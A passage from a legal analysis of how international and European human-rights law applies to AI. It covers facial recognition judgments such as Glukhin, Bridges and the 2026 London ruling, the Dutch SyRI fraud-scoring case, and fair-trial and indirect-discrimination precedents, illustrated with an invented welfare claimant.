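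The reference to AI seems to have been added late. The Committee completed its first reading in March 2026 and invited comments until 30 June, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *Call for inputs on the Draft General Comment No. 38* (2026). The *Note on the Draft CCPR General Comment No. 38 on Article 22* (2026), from the human-rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR), summarises the draft's paragraph on technology. The summary mentions digital surveillance, shutdowns and online repression across borders, but not AI, and the note asks the Committee to explain what states would have to do in practice. In ICNL's *Joint Submission 2026 General comment No 38 on Article 22* (2026), non-governmental organisations proposed adding AI systems, biometrics and algorithmic profiling, which probably influenced the final wording. Governments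 can still disagree about which safeguards the phrase "without proper safeguards" requires.

A UN study also supports the Committee's concern. It concluded that pervasive digital surveillance undermines many interconnected rights and threatens political participation, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds* (2026).

The new comment also shows that transparency can mean something quite different in human-rights law than in AI principles, under which a system's operators should be transparent. Some governments have demanded "public or social transparency" from campaign groups with foreign funding, and the Committee ruled out that justification where states misuse it to target associations, as Marquez reports. Article 22 is therefore weak support for a general principle of transparency, because it partly protects people from such demands.

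### Autonomous weapons and the right to life

Article 6 of the Covenant prohibits the arbitrary deprivation of life but does not mention weapons. In General Comment No. 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that autonomous weapon systems "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is legally responsible for their use. It concluded that states should not develop and deploy such systems, in war or in peace, unless their use has been shown to conform with Article 6 and other international law.

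The comment permits autonomous weapons only if the state establishes in advance that they are lawful. The Committee did not say who should make that assessment or what test to apply. The approach resembles Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The comment supports prior assessment more strongly than human control, because a state that proved its autonomous weapon lawful would satisfy it.

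The comment also supports limited transparency in war. States should generally disclose their criteria for lethal attacks on people or objects, how they identify military targets, and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. A critic could ask on this basis how an army's software selects the targets it proposes.

### UN reports and a resolution on AI

None of the general comments deals with AI as a whole, so the broader analysis comes from less authoritative UN documents. David Kaye, then special rapporteur on freedom of expression, reported on AI to the General Assembly in 2018. The High Commissioner covered AI and privacy in a 2021 report, and the UN Human Rights Office published a taxonomy of the risks of generative AI in 2023. Two other special rapporteurs later reported on AI, Ashwini K.P. on racial discrimination in 2024 and Margaret Satterthwaite on judicial systems in 2025.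 In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI.

| Document | Main articles | A step beyond the treaty's words |
|---|---|---|
| Kaye, 2018 (A/73/348) | ICCPR Art. 19; also Arts. 2, 17 and 26 | Companies should make all their AI code auditable |
| High Commissioner, 2021 (A/HRC/48/31) | UDHR Art. 12; ICCPR Art. 17 | States should suspend the sale and use of high-risk AI until safeguards are in place |
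| UN Human Rights Office taxonomy, 2023 | Rights from the UDHR and both Covenants | Training AI on creators' work without permission threatens the right to property, which the ICCPR does not contain |
| Ashwini K.P., 2024 (A/HRC/56/68) | Mainly the UN treaty against racial discrimination; also ICCPR equality rights | The law should require assessments of AI systems for racial bias |
| Satterthwaite, 2025 (A/80/169) | ICCPR Art. 14 | The right to an independent tribunal points towards a human judge |
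| Resolution 78/265, 2024 | No specific article; recalls the UDHR | States should promote notice, explanation and human oversight of automated decisions |

Kaye argued that the right to hold an opinion includes the ability to form one, and that feeds selected by AI could affect this ability. The right is absolute, which makes the argument attractive but would probably also make a court reluctant to accept it, since advertising and political campaigning shape opinions too. His demand for auditable code is even further from the Covenant's text. Article 19 gives access to public records, and Kaye had to rely on the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights for what companies should do.

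The High Commissioner's proposed moratorium is easier to defend for police systems than for private products. If the police cannot show that a system is accurate or necessary, they cannot justify interfering with anyone's privacy, so suspending its use is a fairly natural step. A halt on sales to private buyers is harder to justify under Article 17, because some of them would use the system lawfully. The report also advised that an AI prediction should not by itself give the police reasonable suspicion against anyone, because it is only a probability.

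UN officials are still extending these arguments to new technologies. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) covers a report by the Secretary-General on neurotechnology and AI in justice systems. It warns that courts could one day admit brain signals from a gaming headset as evidence, which could threaten privacy, freedom of thought and the right to a fair trial. The Secretary-General called for a ban on coercive and abusive uses. Freedom of thought is a promising basis for this ban because the Covenant permits no limits on it, although the drafters had no reason to consider machines that might read thoughts.

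The General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/265 without a vote. The resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human-rights law, but it does not cover military AI. Its passage on explanation and human oversight is good evidence that governments favour both in principle. However, they agreed only to promote them, alongside other policy measures, and did not derive either from an article of the Covenant.

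### Objections by governments

Governments have contested some of the interpretations these documents rely on. For surveillance and weapons, the main dispute is about territory. Article 2(1) of the Covenant protects individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States interprets "and" literally, so a person must meet both conditions, and it repeated this position to the Committee in 2014. On that reading, the Covenant would not restrict American software that intercepted a call between two people in Brazil.

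The UN Human Rights Committee's test is instead whether a person is within the state's power or effective control. In its comment on the right to life, it extended this to people outside any territory the state controls, if the state's activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Its 2026 comment on association likewise prohibits a state from silencing associations abroad, including "by digital means", which would presumably cover spyware on an exiled activist's phone.

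In 2004, the International Court of Justice advised that the Covenant applies to a state's acts in the exercise of its jurisdiction outside its own territory. It did not decide whether a state exercises jurisdiction over someone by intercepting their messages from another country. The Committee's position on remote surveillance remains contested, but it is reasonable, because otherwise a state could avoid the Covenant by spying from a distance.

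Some European governments have limited the Committee's broad reading of Article 26, which it adopted in the Dutch benefit cases of 1987. Switzerland joined the Covenant in 1992 with a reservation confining Article 26 to discrimination in the enjoyment of other Covenant rights. Germany joined the complaints protocol in 1993 with a reservation that keeps the Committee from hearing Article 26 complaints that go beyond those rights. If Ana lived in either country, the Committee would therefore not hear her best argument against her fraud score. The Committee claimed in 1994 that it could decide whether reservations were valid, and the United States, the United Kingdom and France formally disagreed.

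### Few complaints about algorithms

The UN documents cover a wide range of rights and technologies, but individual complaints have tested little of their content. One of the closest decisions is *Madhewoo v. Mauritius* (2021), about a law that required citizens to provide fingerprints for a national identity card. Mr Madhewoo objected that others could copy the fingerprints from the card. The Committee found a violation of Article 17 because the government had not provided enough information about how it would protect the data.

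The decision shows that the Committee will enforce data protection under the Covenant, and that a government cannot win merely by asserting that its system is secure. But the case was about storing fingerprints, not software that ranked people or made predictions about them. If Ana's complaint reached the Committee, its members would have to decide for the first time how much weight to give an office's claim that the score catches fraud, and whether it is reasonable for a false alarm to leave someone without payments for eight weeks.

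## Court judgments on surveillance, privacy and protest

European courts have decided more cases about algorithms than the UN Human Rights Committee, but still only a few. While preparing its AI handbook, the Council of Europe asked governments which cases their courts had heard, and its *Table of domestic caselaw based on the responses received on the questionnaire* (2025) has 19 entries from seven of its 46 member states. France reported seven, the Netherlands six, Italy two, and Czechia, Greece, Switzerland and the United Kingdom one each. One entry is an advisory opinion on a French bill for the 2024 Olympics and another is a decision by the Dutch data protection regulator, so only 17 are judgments. The table probably misses some cases, because it contains only what governments chose to report.

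Article 8 of the European Convention, on private life, comes up in 13 entries. Article 6, on fair trial, comes up in three, and no other article comes up in more than two. Only 11 entries refer to the Convention itself, because some courts relied on national or EU law instead. Two, including the regulator's decision, also refer to the ICCPR, and none refers to the Universal Declaration. The case law on algorithms therefore consists largely of rulings on Article 8. Six of these rulings illustrate how national judges apply it.

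| Court | System | Outcome and main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marseille administrative court | Facial recognition to control access to two high schools | Unlawful: the region had not shown that badges and ordinary cameras would be inadequate |
| Hague Court of Appeal | Software that marked people in Rotterdam as safety risks, after which police could search them without immediate suspicion | Unlawful: the law did not provide for this specifically enough |
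| Swiss Federal Supreme Court | Automated capture of number plates and passengers' images in Lucerne | Unlawful: the law set no clear limits on collecting and keeping the data |
| Amsterdam District Court | Software that watched students through webcams during exams in the pandemic | Lawful: exams in person were impossible, and the university kept recordings for only 30 days |
| French Conseil d'État | Datajust, a tool for estimating injury compensation | Lawful: it was a two-year experiment, and judges were not yet using it |
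| French Conseil d'État | Video-analysis software in a group of French municipalities | Lawful: staff had not activated its facial recognition |

When the authorities lost, the judges objected that the legislation was vague or that the authorities had not tried milder methods. None of these courts banned a technology outright.

### Facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia*

The European Court of Human Rights' *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) is the most direct international ruling on such a system. On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner protesting about the charge. The next day, the underground's anti-extremism police found a photograph of Glukhin while monitoring the internet. Officers took screenshots from a public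 Telegram channel, worked out which station the images showed, and collected security-camera recordings. By 26 August they had his name and home address. On 30 August they arrested him at an underground station and, by his account, told him that facial-recognition cameras had identified him.

Russian law let people demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities, unless they used a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros.

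The Strasbourg judges accepted that the police had used facial recognition twice, to identify Glukhin from the Telegram images and then to find him on the underground, although no police document in the case mentioned it. Russian law did not require officers to record its use or inform anyone of it. The images did not reveal Glukhin's name, but the police had identified him in less than two days and did not explain how. The Russian courts had summarily dismissed his complaint about the police's methods. OVD-Info, an independent human-rights media project, had described many similar arrests of protesters. The Russian government did not answer when the Court asked it directly about facial recognition, but it cited a decree that provided for underground cameras able to identify wanted people. The judges interpreted this as an implicit admission.

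This reasoning could help other applicants, because people seldom know what software an authority has used on them. A government that keeps no records may still lose even if the applicant cannot prove which software was used. But the Court accepted the inference only in "the particular circumstances of the case", and a credible alternative explanation from the government might well defeat it.

### The Court's reasoning under Article 8

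The judges first found a violation of Article 10, on expression, because the authorities had punished a peaceful protest that caused no major disruption. They then considered the right to private life. The Court has long held that police interfere with private life when they store data about someone, even if the data concern only what the person did in public. In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), it had applied this principle to stored photographs that the police could search with facial recognition.

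On lawfulness, the Court accepted that Russian legislation gave the police some basis for what they did, but had "strong doubts" about its quality. One provision allowed them to process biometric data in connection with "the administration of justice", which seemed to cover court proceedings of any kind. The judges called detailed rules and strong safeguards essential for facial recognition, and all the more so when it is live. They could not find the following in Russian law:

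- limits on the situations and purposes for which the police could use the technology
- limits on whom they could target and on the use of sensitive data
- a procedure for authorising its use
- procedures for examining, using and storing the results
- supervision of the police, and remedies for the people affected

The Court did not formally decide whether the legislation failed for these reasons. It examined lawfulness together with necessity, assumed that the police were trying to prevent crime, and based its conclusion on necessity. It therefore did not strictly need the list of safeguards in *Glukhin* to reach its judgment, though other courts have good reason to follow that list.

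In assessing necessity, the Court called the measures "particularly intrusive" and required the highest level of justification for live facial recognition. The data also revealed Glukhin's political opinions. His offence was minor, and nobody had accused him of blocking traffic, damaging property or endangering anyone. The seven judges unanimously found that the measures did not meet a pressing social need. They awarded him 9,800 euros and a further 6,400 euros for costs.

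The Court expressly declined to decide whether the police can ever justify facial recognition. It also found no need to rule on the applicant's complaint under Article 6 that his trial was unfair because there was no prosecutor. The facts made this an easy case. The Russian government had stopped communicating with the Court in March 2022, and Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention that September. A government that published its rules and used the cameras to find people wanted for violent crimes would have a much stronger defence.

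### The earlier judgments behind *Glukhin*

Much of the reasoning came from two British cases, neither of which involved facial recognition. In *S. and Marper* (2008), the police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of two people who had not been convicted. The European Court of Human Rights relied on that judgment for the rule that storing such data interferes with private life, whatever the police later do with it. It also repeated that safeguards matter more when the police process data automatically, and that states may not allow modern scientific techniques "at any cost".

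In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the police had recorded a peace campaigner's attendance at demonstrations in a database on extremism. Some of the protests had involved serious disorder, but he had taken no part in it. The Court found that information about someone's peaceful protests reveals political opinions and needs a higher level of protection. This principle would also be relevant if a police force used software to predict who would attend the next march, though the link between that use and Article 8 would be an inference.

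*Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned intelligence agencies that intercepted communications in bulk and used computers to filter them by search terms. The Court allowed the practice in principle, but required "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must authorise an operation at the outset, officials must assess its necessity and proportionality at each stage, and the operation must be supervised and independently reviewed. British law fell short, partly because a minister approved the warrants. The judges in *Glukhin* did not cite this ruling, although they listed similar safeguards as missing. A lawyer could argue by analogy that the police need independent authorisation to scan faces on a large scale, but the Court has not held that they do.

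### SyRI and the secret risk model

National judges were applying Article 8 to algorithms before *Glukhin*. In February 2020, the Hague District Court ruled on SyRI, a system that combined personal data from many Dutch government bodies to flag people who might be committing fraud. According to the Council of Europe, the court held that the legislation behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The court did not rule on the claims under Articles 6 and 13.

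The judges accepted that the state had a legitimate aim and could use new technology to pursue it. They objected mainly to SyRI's secrecy. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check how the system worked or whether it discriminated against people in the poorer neighbourhoods where the authorities had used it. The legislation also did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

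This is the closest real precedent for Ana, the invented claimant who lost eight weeks of benefit because of a fraud score. If her welfare office refused to say how it calculated the score, she could argue that nobody could check whether the interference with her private life was justified. The precedent would help her less if the office had published the rule that her postcode adds 15 points, because she would then have to argue that the rule itself was unfair.

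### *Bridges* and police discretion

In August 2020, the English Court of Appeal decided *Bridges*, a challenge to South Wales Police's trials of live facial recognition. Cameras scanned faces in public places, software compared them with a watchlist, and the system deleted the data almost immediately if there was no match. The lower court had found an interference with private life but considered it lawful and proportionate.

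The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the scheme gave individual officers too much discretion to be "in accordance with the law". Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, summarised the problem as two open questions: whom the police could put on a watchlist, and where they could place the cameras. One watchlist category was "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The scheme had no criteria for choosing locations.

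Bridges's lawyers proposed some restrictions that neither court considered necessary. For example, they wanted the police to use the cameras only where officers had reason to expect a wanted person, and to put only serious criminals on watchlists.

The Court of Appeal also agreed with the lower court that the interference would have been proportionate if it had been lawful. Bridges was not on a watchlist and the police did not stop him, so the judges considered the effect on him negligible. In their view, the fact that the cameras had affected many other people in the same way did not give it more weight. This reasoning is questionable because, if the effect on each passer-by counts for almost nothing and courts never add the effects together, the police could scan a whole city without changing the result. The Metropolitan Police's current policy is more cautious, since it treats a deployment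 as harder to justify the more people it affects.

Bridges won on two other grounds, under British legislation rather than the European Convention. The force's data protection impact assessment was inadequate, and the force had breached its equality duty by not investigating whether the software might be biased by race or sex.

### The 2026 challenge to London's policy

In April 2026, the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. One claimant was Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge had matched him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The other claimant, Silkie Carlo, is director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. She had stayed away from a demonstration at the King's coronation because the police had announced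 they would use the cameras there.

After the claimants sued in May 2024, the police reviewed their policy and issued a new one that September. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* credits the lawsuit with this change and adds that the police paid Thompson a settlement. The claimants then challenged the new policy, so the judges did not rule on the earlier policy, which was in force when officers stopped Thompson.

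The claimants argued only that officers still had too much discretion under the policy for it to count as "law" under Articles 8, 10 and 11. They accepted that the police had the power to use the technology, and they did not argue that its use was disproportionate.

Holgate and Farbey found that the new policy answered the questions left open in *Bridges*:

- **Why.** The police may use the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, or to find someone whom specific intelligence places at a location.
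- **Who.** Each use has its own list of people eligible for the watchlist. At a crime hotspot, for instance, the list includes people wanted by the courts and those whom the police reasonably suspect of a type of offence common in the area.
- **Where.** The police divide London into hexagons measuring 400 metres from corner to opposite corner. A hexagon qualifies as a crime hotspot if its crime rate, or the increase in that rate, is in the top quarter for its police command area.

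An authorising officer must also consider whether each deployment is proportionate, and refuse it if a less intrusive method would work. The claimants objected that officers could use "operational experience" as well as crime figures to identify hotspots. The judges saw this experience as the organisation's specialist knowledge, which they distinguished from an individual officer's hunch.

The claimants' expert, Professor Martin Utley, estimated that hotspots and their access routes covered 62% of London, counting only roads and paths. The police calculated that the hotspots where they could actually place cameras covered only 7.6% of the city. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports, reasoning that a policy can be lawful even if it covers most of a city, or unlawful even if it covers a small area. This is right about clarity, but it means a requirement of clear rules does little to limit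 the scale of surveillance. A challenge on necessity could have raised that problem directly.

### Why SyRI and *Bridges* failed and the London policy passed

| Case | Stage of the test that decided it | Decisive facts | Result for the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Necessity | Secret risk model, and no duty to tell people it had flagged them | Lost |
| *Bridges* | Lawfulness | No clear limits on watchlists or locations | Lost |
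| *Glukhin* | Necessity | Intrusive technology used against a peaceful protester for a minor offence | Lost |
| London policy | Lawfulness | Published limits on purposes, people and places | Won |

The Metropolitan Police passed the test that South Wales Police had failed, largely because it had written rules on the matters the Court of Appeal had identified. But the judgment does not show that the London scheme would survive the test that SyRI failed. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, criticises the narrowness of the claim for this reason. He also notes that the court left open whether the police had reused watchlists. Some lists for different locations had exactly the same number of names, more than 10,000. The judges accepted that the police might have used one list twice, but treated this as a question of how officers applied the policy.

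A challenge on necessity could still fail in England, because the Court of Appeal considered the effect on Bridges negligible. Thompson would have a stronger case than Bridges, since officers stopped him and threatened him with arrest. He could also rely on *Glukhin*, which was decided after *Bridges*.

Holgate and Farbey did not mention *Glukhin*. They followed *Bridges* in treating live facial recognition as less intrusive than bugging or DNA sampling, and saw no significant change in the technology since 2020. They cited two Strasbourg judgments from 2025, but only on the general requirement of clear law. British courts must take relevant Strasbourg rulings into account, so the omission makes the judgment weaker evidence of what the European Convention requires. Considering *Glukhin* might not have changed the result, because the London policy contains many of the safeguards that Russian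 law lacked. The most obvious gap is that the police authorise their own deployments, but *Glukhin* requires only some authorisation procedure and does not specify that an outside body must run it.

Thompson intends to appeal, according to Page. The police are expanding their use of the cameras. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, they mounted cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures. More than 470,000 people passed them and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force plans to do the same in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail if it cannot use technology to keep pace with criminals. The High Court had declined to consider permanent cameras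 because that would have been speculation, so a later claimant could still raise the issue.

### The AI principles that these judgments support

The link between privacy and Article 8 is settled for police facial recognition, and the SyRI judgment extends it to welfare-fraud profiling in the Netherlands. The link between Article 8 and a requirement of clear legal rules is also settled, at least for the police. Most lists of AI principles do not include this requirement under that name, but the courts decided *Bridges* and the London case on it.

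Transparency has a settled link to Article 8 only as a safeguard against abuse. The public must be able to find the rules the police operate under, and the Dutch judges treated a risk model's secrecy as a reason the state could not justify using it. But no court in these cases held that Article 8 gives each person a right to see an algorithm or to have its output explained.

Other national courts came much closer to requiring explainability. According to the Council of Europe table, Greece's highest administrative court ruled that the reasons given for an automated refusal of a subsidy must include the main stages of the calculation and the facts it used. The Dutch Council of State required authorities to disclose the data and algorithms behind environmental permits. Italy's Council of State objected to an opaque program that had assigned teachers to schools, and saw the irrational results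 as evidence that such decisions need human oversight. These cases show that judges can enforce explainability, but the table records no reference to the European Convention in any of them, so they support an argument from national administrative law better than one from Article 8.

Under the London policy, trained officers must examine every match, and an alert alone should not normally justify an arrest. The High Court did not hold that Article 8 requires human oversight. Such oversight has limits, since the officers who stopped Thompson questioned him even though they doubted that he was the man on the watchlist. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal considered it crucial that the system deleted unmatched faces before any person could see them. People the software does not flag have more privacy when no human looks at their data.

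Accuracy was even less central to these cases. The High Court recorded that the London system had produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces between January and early September 2024, and 12 false alerts in the first nine months or so of 2025. It did not set a maximum error rate or decide whether Article 8 requires one. A system that misidentifies people could therefore still pass the legal test applied in London if the rules for using it were clear enough.

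Thompson also feared that the police would place cameras disproportionately in areas with large Black communities, but his lawyers barely developed the argument. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, accepted that if the policy had a discriminatory effect, it might not have the quality of law that the European Convention requires. They cited a police witness's uncontested account of a 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory, which found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender. But the test measured how well the software recognised faces, so it could not show whether the police chose locations fairly.

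## Fair trial and discrimination: applying older case law to algorithms

Most of the judgments on facial recognition and fraud scoring are about privacy. A lawyer arguing that an algorithm discriminated or made a trial unfair has to reason by analogy from cases about filing forms, seized emails and school tests. The European Court of Human Rights' *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) collects many of these cases under Articles 10, 6 and 14. The Court's Registry, its permanent staff, wrote it as a background paper for a judicial seminar in 2025. The Registry acknowledges that the Court has not yet had many AI cases and says it is not trying to predict future rulings. The paper does not bind the Court.

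To argue by analogy, a lawyer identifies the rule in an older case and the judges' reason for it, then shows that the reason also applies to the new facts. Two Article 10 cases show how hard that last step can be. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the Court let Estonia hold a commercial news portal liable for readers' extreme comments, which had stayed online for about six weeks. In *Magyar Jeti v. Hungary* (2018), it ruled against strict liability for a company that had linked to a defamatory interview, reasoning that a link gives access to content without controlling it. If an AI summary on a search engine repeats a libel from someone else's website, the search company will compare the summary to a link, and the victim will reply that the company's own software composed the sentence. Neither ruling settles this dispute, because in both cases people outside the company had supplied the offending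 words.

### Access to a court

Article 6 requires that people have a practical opportunity to bring a claim before a court. In *Xavier Lucas v. France* (2022), the e-filing case that the Council of Europe handbook relies on, a lawyer wanted to challenge an arbitration award. The online form had no option for this, so he would have had to describe the application in inaccurate legal terms. The appeal court accepted a paper version, but France's Court of Cassation insisted on electronic filing. The Strasbourg court accepted that states may make e-filing compulsory for lawyers, but found that insisting on it in this case was excessively formalistic. In *Farcaş v. Romania* (2018), creditors of an insolvent company lost track of the proceedings because the authorities published court documents only in a bulletin. They could not afford the paper edition and had no internet access.

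These cases support human oversight in the sense that someone must be able to step in when software blocks a claim. The analogy is close if a court's system rejects an appeal it cannot classify. It is much weaker if software helps decide the appeal, because the applicant has then reached a court. Neither ruling requires a human judge. The UN special rapporteur on judicial independence relied on the Covenant for that idea.

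Human error can also cause a violation. In *Daugaard Sorensen v. Denmark* (2024), a rape prosecution collapsed because prosecutors sent a decision by registered post when they should have used the state's digital mailbox, and the letter never arrived. The Court found violations of Articles 3 and 8, but had no reason to doubt the digital system.

### Disclosure of evidence

Prosecutors must disclose all material evidence for or against the accused, and may withhold it only where strictly necessary. In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights considered how this rule applies to very large data sets. Prosecutors investigating the collapsed bank Kaupþing held an estimated 20 million emails. They searched their data with a program called Clearwell, tagged and then reviewed potentially relevant documents, and gave the trial court about 6,300 pages. Four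 convicted businessmen complained that they had not been able to run their own searches.

The Court treated the full collection and the tagged documents differently. Prosecutors did not know what was in the full collection, so they had no advantage over the defence. The defence should, however, in principle have a say in the criteria for relevance. Refusing further searches of the tagged documents would in principle raise an issue under Article 6. But the men had not formally asked a court for access or specified what they were looking for, and the Court found no violation by six votes to one.

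Judge Pavli dissented. He compared the demand for specifics to asking for the location of a "needle within a haystack" and argued that prosecutors should provide searchable access by default. His argument is persuasive because the prosecutors had also started searching without knowing what they would find.

Under the principle of equality of arms, neither side may be at a disadvantage. The Council of Europe infers from this that parties should know what role an AI system played and what criteria it used. The Icelandic case supports only part of this inference, because the businessmen wanted to use the search program, not to examine how it worked. If prosecutors used a system that learned from examples which documents to select, the defence might have no readable list of criteria to discuss. A court could instead let the defence check a random sample of the rejected documents, but that would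 extend the ruling.

*Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, comes closer to a dispute about an algorithm's output. After the attempted coup of July 2016, Turkish courts convicted Yalçınkaya, a teacher, of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. The decisive evidence was that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app which, according to the intelligence agency, only members used. The agency had copied data from ByLock's server but did not give prosecutors the raw data until December, three months after his arrest. He asked to see the data and to have independent experts examine them, but the Turkish courts did not respond to either request.

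The Strasbourg judges noted that electronic evidence is easier to damage or manipulate than other evidence, and that its complexity can make it harder for courts to verify. They did not consider this a reason to apply Article 6 more strictly or more leniently. They accepted that Yalçınkaya had used the app, since phone records matched the server data. They also accepted that there might have been good reasons to withhold the raw data.

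The judges still found the trial unfair. The Turkish courts had not explained why the applicant could not see the data, and had decided his appeal before the contents of his messages arrived. They had also ignored his argument that anyone could download ByLock from public sites for about two years. The intelligence agency itself had recorded more than 100,000 downloads from Google's app store and at least 500,000 from other sites, compared with about 215,000 users on the server.

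This reasoning applies well to software that classifies people. A system may correctly identify a fact, such as a person's use of an app, while the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. *Yalçınkaya* gives a defendant strong grounds to demand a chance to challenge both. The Court also described the problem as systemic, with about 8,500 similar applications pending (European Court of Human Rights, *Judgment concerning Türkiye*, 2023).

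The analogy is weaker if software only leads the police to a suspect and the court convicts him on fingerprints. It may also fail if a defendant demands a program's source code. The Court required adequate safeguards but did not require full disclosure, so a trial might be fair if the judge gave reasons for protecting a trade secret and let an independent expert test the program.

### Impartiality

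The Icelandic businessmen won on a different complaint. The son of a Supreme Court judge who heard their appeal had headed the bank's legal department while the bank was suing two of them, and he was still a paid consultant to the bank during the appeal. The Court found that this family link justified doubts about the tribunal's impartiality. It considers such doubts separately from personal bias, which it presumes absent unless someone proves it and which nobody alleged here.

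Lawyers could use this objective test to support a principle of unbiased AI, because it doesn't require proof of what anyone was thinking. If a court bought sentencing software from a company that also ran private prisons, a defendant could object to the company's interest in longer sentences. But if the complaint is that the software overestimates risk for one ethnic group, the test probably doesn't apply, because it concerns judges and their connections to a case, and inaccurate training data do not connect a judge to either side.

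*Paraskeva Todorova v. Bulgaria* (2010) is a better precedent for that complaint. A Bulgarian court refused to suspend a Roma woman's prison sentence, partly because it believed that members of her minority did not see a suspended sentence as a conviction. The Strasbourg Court found a violation of Article 14 together with Article 6. A defendant's risk score can also be based on the conduct of a group. But the Bulgarian judges gave their reasoning in writing, and someone challenging a score would first have to find out how it worked.

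### Reasoned decisions

Courts must give adequate reasons for their judgments. How much they must explain depends on the decision, but in *Moreira Ferreira v. Portugal (no. 2)* (2017) the Court said that parties should expect "a specific and explicit reply" to decisive arguments. Yalçınkaya won partly because the Turkish courts failed to give such replies.

This rule supports explainability in court, but it does not create a duty to explain a model. Suppose a judge sends a man to prison instead of giving him probation, partly because software rates his risk of reoffending as 8 out of 10. His lawyer objects that the score counts his brother's convictions. If the score is decisive, the judge has to answer the objection. She could explain how the software calculated the score, or she could disregard it and rely on the man's two earlier breaches of probation. Those breaches would be an adequate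 reason even if nobody had explained the model.

If nobody can explain a software-generated score, the duty to give reasons probably prevents a judge from basing a sentence on it. This restricts how courts use opaque software, but it does not oblige developers to make the software understandable. Because the duty applies to courts and not to welfare offices or banks, it cannot establish a general right to an explanation.

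Two other rulings are relevant to judgments drafted by AI. In *Cerovšek and Božičnik v. Slovenia* (2017), the Court found a violation because judges who had not taken part in the trials wrote the reasons for the applicants' convictions, in place of the judge who had convicted them. In *Iancu v. Romania* (2021), it found no violation where an assistant judge who had attended the hearings drafted the reasons and the court's president signed for a judge who had retired. If a judge announced a verdict and then had a language model invent the reasons, the case would resemble *Cerovšek* more than *Iancu*. The analogy with *Cerovšek* would be weaker if the judge had decided on the reasons and checked that the draft expressed them.

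### Indirect discrimination and *D.H.*

Direct discrimination is an unjustified difference in treatment between people in relevantly similar situations, based on a characteristic such as ethnic origin. If a welfare office's fraud software added 15 points to a claimant's risk score for having foreign parents, that would be direct discrimination unless the office could justify it. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule unjustifiably disadvantages a group that shares such a characteristic.

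The leading case on indirect discrimination is *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007). Eighteen Roma children challenged their placement in special schools for children with mental disabilities. The authorities had relied on tests they gave to all children. According to the case report *D.H. and Others v. Czech Republic* (2008), the European Roma Rights Center collected figures showing that 56% of pupils placed in special schools in Ostrava in 1999 were Roma. A Roma child was more than 27 times as likely as other children to attend a special school, according to ESCR-Net's *Participatory implementation of D.H. case promotes inclusion of Roma children*.

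The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Major Conclusions from the D.H. and Others v. Czech Republic Judgment* (2007) records that the Court found, by 13 votes to 4, discrimination in access to education. The tests had been designed for the majority population, and nobody had considered Roma children's language and culture when interpreting the results. The judges saw a danger that the tests were biased. According to the case digest *DH v Czech Republic*, statistics can establish that a practice disproportionately harms a group, and the public body must then provide evidence of an objective and reasonable justification.

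Software developers may build a system mainly on data about the majority and apply it to everyone, much as Czech officials did with their tests. The main difficulty for an applicant is that differences produced by software will often be much smaller than 27 to 1.

### What an applicant must prove

The invented case of Ana, who lost eight weeks of benefit because of a fraud score, shows how the argument would work. Suppose her parents came from abroad and her city has 10,000 claimants. The software flags 10% of the 2,000 claimants with foreign parents, which is 200 people, and 4% of the other 8,000, which is 320. Under Article 14, Ana has to show that:

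1. her complaint falls within the area of another right, such as property or private life
2. she belongs to a protected group, here one defined by national or ethnic origin
3. the software puts that group at a disadvantage compared with people in a similar situation.

She has a good argument on the third point, because claimants with foreign parents are 2.5 times as likely to lose their payments. If the software had flagged both groups at the overall rate of 5.2%, it would have flagged about 104 of these 2,000 claimants, not 200. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. In a small town with 20 claimants in one group and 75 in the other, the same percentages would mean two flags and three, too few to prove much.

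If the Court accepts the figures, the burden shifts to the government. It can argue that the software prevents fraud, but it must also show that the method is proportionate. If inspection results showed that the office could drop the extra points for certain postcodes and still catch nearly as much fraud, those points would be hard to justify. In *Wa Baile v. Switzerland* (2024), about a police check on a dark-skinned man at a railway station, the government lost partly because it could not rebut a presumption of discrimination. A government could fail in the same way if its welfare office did not understand its own software.

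The burden of proof shifts only once Ana has enough evidence of discrimination, and the figures she needs are hard to get. Campaigners in the Czech case could count pupils, but nobody outside the welfare office can count the claimants it flags. The office may not record where claimants' parents were born, sometimes for good privacy reasons.

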